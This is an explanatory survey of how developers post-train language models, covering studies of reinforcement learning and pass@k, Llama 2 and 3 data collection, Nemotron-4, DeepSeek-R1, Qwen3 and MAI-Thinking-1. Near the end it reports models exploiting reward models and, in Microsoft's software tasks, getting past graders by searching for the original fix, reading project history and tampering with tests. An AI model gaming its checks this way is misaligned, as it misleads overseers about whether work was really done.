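Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured what such a search requires in a text game. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock rarely changes, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

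In the reinforcement learning stage, the models made groups of attempts at the same problem. A model could learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt made the switch and succeeded. The researchers used the starting model's probabilities to calculate the expected number of such groups in a run. A model had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

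All 90 runs failed to learn the switch when it appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games. They made it rarer instead, because they kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original amount of training to have an even chance of being learned.

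Some of these models needed hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn a rule that fits in a sentence. The figure of 35 groups won't carry over to frontier models, since it varied with the learning rate, the optimiser and the model's size even within this game. But the experiment shows why it matters whether a base model succeeds once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

### What pass@k measures

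Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is 92% for 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

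| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning made models far better at solving problems on a single attempt but left them unable to solve some problems they could solve before. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several model families. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

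| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RLVR training it solved 19, all among those 23. To check whether the base model was only guessing, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 hard GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ways to reason. Distillation did expand what a model could solve, because the model learned from a stronger teacher's solutions.

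If reinforcement learning only makes likely solutions likelier, a better sampling method might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports a method that nearly matched GRPO on several tests by using more compute on each answer. Zhang and colleagues tried it on harder problems. On MATH-500 it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%, and on AIME it brought no consistent gain. They limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so a higher limit might help.

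Zhang and colleagues also found that raising accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage. Their mixture of the two models, in which one supplied 4% of the tokens, solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reinforcement-trained model.

### Longer training and different tasks

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. NVIDIA's ProRL team argued that it could. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on a related model, describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model improving, the team periodically reset the reference version used to limit its drift. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic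 puzzles.

Those gains don't settle the dispute, because a model can improve that much just by becoming more reliable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises the stronger claim that prolonged training can uncover behaviour the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included NVIDIA researchers, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. Across all the tests, the second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, most of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version still outperformed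 its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

This is strong evidence that most of ProRL's gain was in reliability, and some evidence of a smaller gain of another kind. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added after distillation.

Other experiments have found clearer expansion of models' abilities on tasks that the base model knew less well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports higher pass@k on logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics, but also reports that the results change with model size and sampling settings. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models went from no successes on some families of programming-like tasks to mastery. The researchers first rewarded partial progress and then only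 complete solutions, so the models could learn before their first success.

The choice of training problems may also explain some of the losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model already solves. Although ordinary RLVR can lower overall pass@256, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

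*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that require one search to find out what to search for next. With 64 attempts at each question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 77 of 100 before reinforcement training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. This result is only suggestive, because a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is more convincing. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model did not, and the reverse was true of only one.

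Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed in 12% of attempts. The trained model can then solve a problem that its base version would fail in any test of practical size, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

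Qu (2026) therefore argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no single answer. Qu proposes testing, before training, whether the base model ever produces a full solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out the individual steps when it doesn't have to combine them. If full solutions already appear, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If the model can only do the steps separately, it needs help combining them, and if it can't do some of the steps, it has to learn those first. Qu has tested the framework only on synthetic tasks with three small models, but it gives developers a reason to add mid-training, which can help a model produce successes for reinforcement learning to reward.

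## What developers reported up to 2024: fewer demonstrations, more comparisons

Researchers ran most of the experiments above on models built by others. In 2023 and 2024, Meta and NVIDIA published detailed accounts of what data they chose to buy for their own products. Meta's account of Llama 2 is the most relevant to LIMA. The company's researchers cited the LIMA paper, agreed with it about demonstrations, and then collected more than a million comparisons.

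### Stopping at 27,540 demonstrations

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after the LIMA paper. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned its base models into chat models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Meta's Llama 2 team started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets, but many of these lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. The team then hired outside vendors, whose annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, such as a request for a poem to help remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, and the poem itself. Results "notably improved" when the team set aside millions of third-party examples and used a smaller number of the vendors' examples instead. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, having found that tens of thousands were enough, and described the finding as "similar in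 spirit" to LIMA's.

Meta's total is 27 times LIMA's thousand and about twice the number used for InstructGPT, so LIMA and the Llama 2 paper agree more on using fewer demonstrations than on how many to use. Meta published no scores for the change, and its demonstrations differed from the third-party examples in source and quality as well as number. The papers are also not fully independent, because Mike Lewis and Omer Levy, who co-wrote LIMA, reviewed early versions of the Llama 2 paper.

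Meta then examined 180 examples by hand, checking the annotators' answers against answers from the fine-tuned model. The model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. More human answers of the same standard would probably have taught the model little, so Meta moved more of its annotation effort to comparisons.

The paper also contains a smaller result that supports LIMA. The team collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, and labelled each with the date of the question. In dozens of manual tests, the resulting model reliably organised what it knew by time. The base model had presumably learned the order of events in pretraining and needed only a few examples to start using it.

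### Judging instead of writing

Many members of the team had wanted more demonstrations at first, because each one gives a denser training signal than a comparison. They came to believe that demonstrations limit how good a model can become. Annotators differ in how well they write, and a model that imitates all of them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. Even a perfect imitator would write no better than the most skilled annotator. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. With comparisons, the reward model learned to give the worst answers low scores, and the team found that such answers gradually disappeared over successive versions.

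This argument depends on people judging responses more consistently than they write them, which Touvron and colleagues call only "arguably" true. In their final helpfulness evaluation, three people rated each pair of responses, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. This noise is a reason to collect many comparisons, since individual errors partly cancel out.

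### Fourteen weekly batches

To make a comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, and chose the better one. The annotator then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Meta asked for a single choice between two responses so that it could cover a wider range of prompts.

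| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 799 |

The last batch alone had nine times as many comparisons as Meta had demonstrations. The batches grew because Meta added annotators and the annotators got faster with practice. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and it deliberately collected more long conversations.

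Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave a figure of 3 million comparisons for Llama 2. That total appears to include about 1.5 million from public datasets, which Meta sampled from to train its reward models.

### Adding a margin to the loss

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used InstructGPT's ranking loss but subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

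loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

The margin depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Meta tried two scales, and the larger one runs from 0 to 3. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, a gap of 1.

| Annotator's rating | Margin | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Better | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
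| Slightly better | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The last column shows how quickly the loss falls as the gap grows. The margin trains the reward model to put more distance between a good response and a much worse one. Without it, every row would look like the last row, and the model would treat a narrow preference the same as an obvious one.

The margin made little difference. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the reward model agreed with annotators 62.5% of the time without the margin and 62.9% with the margin at its larger scale. Agreement rose more, from 79.1% to 80.7%, for pairs in which one response was significantly better.

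### Why Meta kept collecting comparisons

As the weekly batches arrived, the team trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy improved with model size and with more data, and it had not levelled off even with all the comparisons Meta had. Touvron and colleagues saw this as a sign that more annotation would help. They consider the reward model's accuracy one of the most important proxies for the quality of the final chat model.

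Meta also needed new comparisons because a reward model becomes less reliable as the chat model improves. The reward model is trained on responses from particular versions of the chat model, and later versions respond differently. Suppose an early version often replies to a question about a train journey with another question about a train. Comparisons of these responses train the reward model to score answers above questions. Once the chat model always answers, the reward model has to rank two correct explanations, but its training included few comparisons of that kind.

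The team found that accuracy can fall quickly when this happens. It therefore collected comparisons of responses from the latest chat models before each new round of tuning. A developer who works this way can't collect all its comparisons at the start, however carefully it selects them.

The choices also became harder as the chat model improved, with annotators reporting many more near ties and fewer clear preferences. The final helpfulness reward model matched their choices on 80.7% of pairs in which one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near ties, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model therefore probably learned less from each later comparison than from each earlier one, so Meta would have needed more comparisons to make further progress.

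### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

Meta used the improving reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, it used only rejection sampling, in which the latest model generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best response, and the team fine-tuned on the selected responses. This produced new demonstrations that no one had to write. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated responses, and the team fine-tuned the smaller models on the ones selected from it, a form of distillation.

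The team trained V3 only on responses from V2, and V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team added the best responses from all earlier rounds, which largely solved the problem.

After V4, Meta followed rejection sampling with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. A PPO run had 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses in total. Each iteration took roughly 330 seconds for the largest model, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours.

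In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, so the result provides little evidence about those abilities.

Llama 2 thus supports the less-is-more thesis for demonstrations, since Meta stopped collecting them when it could have bought more. It contradicts the thesis for preference data, since Meta kept increasing its purchases and still saw room for improvement, but only in its reward models. Apart from an experiment with safety data, the team did not report how the chat model would have performed with fewer comparisons. Later versions were better, but they also benefited from more rounds of training and changes of method, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much the last few hundred thousand comparisons improved the chat model.

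### Six rounds for Llama 3

In April 2024, Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 followed in July with a model of 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its development. Post-training took six rounds, each with four main steps:

1. Annotators compared responses from recent models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons available so far.
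2. A recent chat model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked the best.
3. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses, on other synthetic examples and on a small amount of human-curated data.
4. It trained the result further with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Meta replaced PPO with DPO because DPO needed less computing on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Following the lesson from Llama 2, it used recent comparisons in the last step because they match what the current model is likely to write. Meta also discarded pairs whose responses were too similar, and trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. It dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because the benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew.

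In supervised fine-tuning, the model now generated most of the answers it was trained to reproduce. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the AI engineering podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that Llama 3's post-training "doesn't have any human written answers there basically". There were exceptions. Besides the human-curated data, annotators could edit the response they preferred, creating a third response that ranked above the other two. But people now mainly wrote prompts, chose between answers and corrected them.

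General English made up 82% of Meta's comparisons but 53% of its fine-tuning examples. Code, reasoning and tool use made up 13% of the comparisons and 36% of the fine-tuning examples. One likely reason is that a program can often check code or a calculation, whereas judging ordinary conversation relies more on people.

### Filtering by quality and difficulty

Meta used more data but still filtered it. Early synthetic answers contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. A remaining example counted as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the highest possible rating. The two methods often disagreed, and combining them identified more of the good examples than either did alone.

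Llama models also estimated how difficult each example was, partly by counting the separate intentions in the prompt. To remove near duplicates, Meta grouped similar conversations and ranked each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. Working down each ranking, it kept only examples that differed enough from those already chosen. LIMA had pursued quality and variety by hand with a thousand examples, and Meta automated a similar process for a far larger collection.

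For code, Meta at first filtered strictly, keeping only responses that a Llama model had marked as both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the responses to the hardest prompts until they met the filter's criteria, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

### Synthetic code and execution feedback

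Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for supervised fine-tuning. It considered synthetic data cheaper and easier to scale than human annotation, and less limited by annotators' expertise. It also trained a separate coding model on another trillion tokens, mostly code, to help produce the examples and collect better human annotations.

Training on a larger model's answers significantly improved the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger Llama to learn from. In Meta's initial experiments, training it on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. LIMO and s1 avoided this problem by using strong teacher models.

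Meta's solution was to add information by running the code. It produced about a million dialogues in the following way:

1. The model read a random piece of code and wrote a programming problem inspired by it.
2. It wrote a solution and explained its reasoning in comments.
3. Software checked the solution for syntax errors and other common faults.
4. The model wrote tests, and a computer ran them on the solution.
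5. If a check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

Meta kept only dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision, so the feedback recovered many examples that a simple filter would have thrown away. The model wrote its own tests and could change them when a solution failed, so a wrong solution could pass a wrong test.

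Another 1.2 million dialogues covered tasks such as explaining and documenting code, where running the code is less useful for judging an answer. The model wrote, for example, an explanation of existing code. It then tried to reconstruct the code from the explanation alone and judged how closely the result matched the original. Meta kept the examples with the highest scores. For less common programming languages, the model translated code from widely used ones, and software checked that the translations ran.

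These methods all gave the model information beyond its own first answer, such as an error message or a piece of existing code to compare against. Rejection sampling did something similar for conversation by using a reward model trained on human comparisons. Meta's result with the largest model is therefore evidence against training on unchecked output, but not against synthetic data in general. Meta didn't publish scores with and without execution feedback, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

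### Nemotron-4 and its 20,000 human annotations

NVIDIA used far less human data for a model of similar size. According to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), it used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for preferences. Its pipeline generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training.

The 10,000 preference examples trained a reward model that rated responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the highest score at the time. This suggests that a strong base model and detailed ratings can make up for having far fewer human judgments, which complicates the lesson from Llama 2. However, the two companies used different tests, so their accuracy figures are not comparable.

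NVIDIA then used this reward model, trained on a small amount of human data, to judge hundreds of thousands of pairs of synthetic responses. When a problem had a known answer or a program could check the result, NVIDIA used the answer or the program instead.

| Stage | Examples | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code | 800,000 | 6.79 | 77.6% | 70.7% | 46.4% |
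| General fine-tuning | 200,000 | 7.99 | 87.9% | 66.5% | 61.4% |
| DPO | 160,000 | 7.90 | 88.5% | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| RPO, first round | 300,000 | 8.21 | 91.1% | 70.7% | 78.2% |
| RPO, third round | 300,000 | 8.22 | 92.3% | 73.2% | 79.9% |

RPO, or reward-aware preference optimization, is NVIDIA's variation on DPO. DPO trains the model to separate the preferred response from the rejected one, even if the rejected one is nearly as good. RPO trains the model to match the size of the difference in reward, which is similar to the margin in Llama 2's loss.

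The code stage raised the HumanEval score from the base model's 57.3% to 70.7%, and NVIDIA found that improving coding required a substantial amount of data. Preference training then added 18.5 points on the instruction-following test IFEval. Part of that gain probably came from training on prompts similar to the test's, since NVIDIA had built some of its training prompts from IFEval's own instruction templates. The preference data also included prompts from GSM8K's training set.

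NVIDIA generated its first data with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Mistral. The model trained on this data surpassed Mixtral and generated the data for the next iteration. NVIDIA concludes that a model can become better than the one that generated its training data. This doesn't contradict Meta's experience, because NVIDIA was also training stronger base models and filtering the synthetic answers.

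The figure of 20,000 understates the human contribution. NVIDIA also took prompts from real users' conversations and included public datasets, some with human annotations. The people who made Mixtral's training data also contributed indirectly.

### Totals that developers did not publish

| Model | Human demonstrations | Human preference data | Model-generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | Not published |
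| Llama 3, April 2024 | Part of over 10 million | Part of over 10 million | Not published |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Not published | Not published | Over 25 million |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 1.4 million |

The Llama 3 figures come from model cards, the short descriptions that accompany a release. In April, Meta reported over 10 million human-annotated examples but didn't separate demonstrations from comparisons. That is about seven times the Llama 2 total, although the two figures may not count the same thing. For Llama 3.1, Meta split each conversation into a separate example for every turn. If it did the same in April, the 10 million examples would represent far fewer conversations.

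The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* reports over 25 million synthetic examples but gives no total for human data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks the data down only by percentage. The percentages don't yield reliable counts because Meta repeated some of the best sources several times in the final mixture and used only part of others.

Meta also didn't publish how many responses it generated and rejected. It generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and kept only the best one, so it discarded at least nine for every one it used.

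## What developers reported in 2025 and 2026: reinforcement learning in several stages

For Llama 3, people mostly wrote prompts and chose between the model's answers. In developers' reports from the next two years, the main unit of data is instead a task with a grader. The task might be a math problem with a known answer, or a software bug with tests that fail until someone fixes it.

Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 went out of date as the chat model improved. A task whose answer a program can check stays useful for longer, until the model gets it right every time. For example, a journey from 9:40 to 13:05 takes 3 hours 25 minutes whichever version of the model answers, so a program can keep checking new attempts against the same answer.

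### R1-Zero, trained without demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives an unusually full account of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It built two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It trained one of them, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning, because it hypothesized that human examples of reasoning might stop the model from finding better methods.

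A short template told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags. Programs gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags. DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training runs, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The responses also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model an example of someone checking their work.

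Each training step used 32 questions and 16 attempts (rollouts) at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The number of different questions is less clear, though it doesn't affect that total. DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions, but its breakdown of the reinforcement learning data lists only about 80,000 for reasoning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic.

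R1-Zero takes the less-is-more thesis further than LIMA did, since it used no demonstrations, but its training still took millions of rollouts. The base model already solved some of these problems, so part of the gain may come from solving them more reliably.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same problem. For attempt i with reward r_i, it calculates an advantage:

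A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the model attempts the train problem four times, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 of 4 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

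A rare success gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL

Here ρ_i is the updated model's probability of producing attempt i, divided by the probability when the attempt was generated. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a successful attempt by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. DeepSeek set β to a small value, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started.

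PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing.

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail (the last row of the table). With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 93% for a problem that the model solves 15% of the time, but only 1.6% for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. GRPO therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. It also needs harder problems as the model improves, because the model stops learning from problems it always solves.

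### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

| Stage | Data | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Cold start" fine-tuning | Thousands of demonstrations | Readable reasoning |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning tasks | Programs' grades and a reward for keeping to one language |
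| 3. Supervised fine-tuning | 804,745 demonstrations | Correct answers from stage 2, plus general examples |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning tasks and about 66,000 general prompts | Programs' grades and two reward models |

The cold start is the stage closest to LIMA. DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve the experience of users, who find reasoning more engaging when it reads like first-person thought.

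In the third stage, the model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. That produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples, many of them reused from an earlier model, covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. That is more than 5,000 times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples. DeepSeek used the full set to fine-tune the base model again and to train the smaller distilled models that the s1 paper compared with its own.

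The last stage took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added the general prompts and the reward models only for the final 400, because longer training on preference rewards led the model to exploit them. In one such run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters, judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled.

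DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, came from the same base model as R1, so differences between the two come from post-training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged preference) | 70.0% | 87.6% |
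| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

This is strong evidence against the broadest reading of LIMA, that a good base model needs little post-training of any kind. V3 was already a capable assistant, and different post-training doubled its score on hard mathematics. Memorisation probably does not explain the gain on CNMO 2024, because the competition took place after DeepSeek had finished collecting the base model's training data. The small loss on IFEval shows that the extra training did not help everywhere.

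### Two developers that cut their data

Among the developers' reports, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the strongest support for small datasets. Its largest model went through four stages: a cold start, reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuning to add a mode that answers without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. The second stage used only 3,995 problems. Alibaba chose problems that were new to the model, within its reach, as hard as possible and spread across many subjects. In 170 training steps, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

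Alibaba also advises using as few examples and training steps as possible in the cold start. This stage is meant to give the model basic reasoning patterns, and too much imitation could limit what it later learns through reinforcement learning.

The figure of 3,995 applies to one of the four stages. The model already scored 70.1% when that stage began, partly because it had learned from solutions written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba then fine-tuned the model again and applied general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring rules. Its smaller models mostly skipped these stages and learned from the larger models instead, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours.

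*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, reported deeper cuts. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its fine-tuning examples and removed more than half as too easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, it removed 95%. Larger models may need fewer demonstrations, as experiments with Llama 3 had already suggested. But Meta didn't publish the size of the original collection or a comparison of scores with and without the cuts. If the collection had been as large as Llama 3.1's 25 million synthetic examples, the remaining 5% would still be 1.25 million.

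Meta gave the same reason as Alibaba. It had found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could "over-constrain the model" and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics most. It therefore switched to light fine-tuning, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning and then a light round of DPO. During reinforcement learning, it kept retesting prompts on the latest model and dropped those that had become easy.

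Both companies therefore support LIMA's advice about demonstrations, but their reason counts against the wider less-is-more thesis. They cut back on imitation so that the model could gain more from a larger stage of reinforcement learning.

### From a few thousand problems to millions of rollouts

Alibaba doesn't say how many attempts the model made at its 3,995 problems, only that a large batch and many rollouts per problem helped. Even with the number of steps fixed at 170, the total could vary widely.

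| Problems per step | Attempts at each | Total rollouts | Average attempts per problem over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 87,000 | 22 |
| 128 | 64 | 1.4 million | 349 |
| 256 | 128 | 5.6 million | 1,394 |

The first row uses DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero, which are probably too low for a developer that recommends large batches. The other two rows are assumptions, but neither is unreasonably high. The middle row uses 8,192 rollouts per step, as Cheng and colleagues did in their academic experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model.

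In the middle row, the model writes and a program grades 1.4 million solutions. If each solution is 6,000 tokens long, about the average for the mathematics examples in R1's third stage, the solutions total 8.4 billion tokens. The same run could therefore be described as using a small dataset, if we count problems, or as large-scale training, if we count rollouts.

### MAI-Thinking-1 and its specialists

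Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger set of task counts. It describes a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Unlike the developers of LIMO and s1, the team had no teacher model whose reasoning it could copy, because it used no outputs from other companies' models. Its reinforcement learning began from a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces.

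The team used the same method to train three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. The first two trained on the following tasks.

| Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Science and mathematics problems | More than 5 million, including over 550,000 in the hardest group |
| Competitive programming problems | 160,000 |
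| Software engineering tasks from real projects | 265,617 |
| Synthetic tool-use tasks | More than 130,000, in over 150 environments |

The software tasks show how many candidates a team may discard to reach its final set. The team began with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub, and found 4.87 million that suited the purpose and had a linked description of the problem. An AI agent built a working copy of the software for 2.08 million of these. The team then ran each project's tests before and after the human programmer's fix and kept a task only if at least one test changed from failing to passing, which left 745,452. Further checks for unreliable tests and other faults reduced these to 265,617.

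In training, the model gets the old code and the description but not the tests used to grade it. It has to make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. Microsoft found models getting around even this grader by searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's stored history and tampering with the tests. It responded by restricting network access, deleting the later history and restoring the test files before grading.

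The model first made 16 attempts at each problem. If between 5% and 80% succeeded, it went on to a full group of 128, and Microsoft trained on the problem only if the success rate for that group was between 10% and 80%. The runs lasted many thousands of steps. A training batch held up to 12,000 attempts, so a thousand steps could use as many as 12 million, not counting those the filters discarded.

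Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over these runs. The final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. These gains are good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model for a long time, but they don't isolate the effect of more reinforcement learning. During the science and mathematics run, the team also moved to newer base models and raised the maximum answer length in steps from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It restarted training several times after numerical errors made the run collapse.

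### A plateau at a million examples

The team restarted runs, or moved them to a new base model, by fine-tuning on solutions the model had written during reinforcement learning, a method it calls self-distillation. Its experiments with this method bear directly on the less-is-more thesis. About a million reasoning traces were enough to match the model that had written them. Much larger sets added little and risked narrowing the model's range of answers, which would leave less to explore when reinforcement learning resumed.

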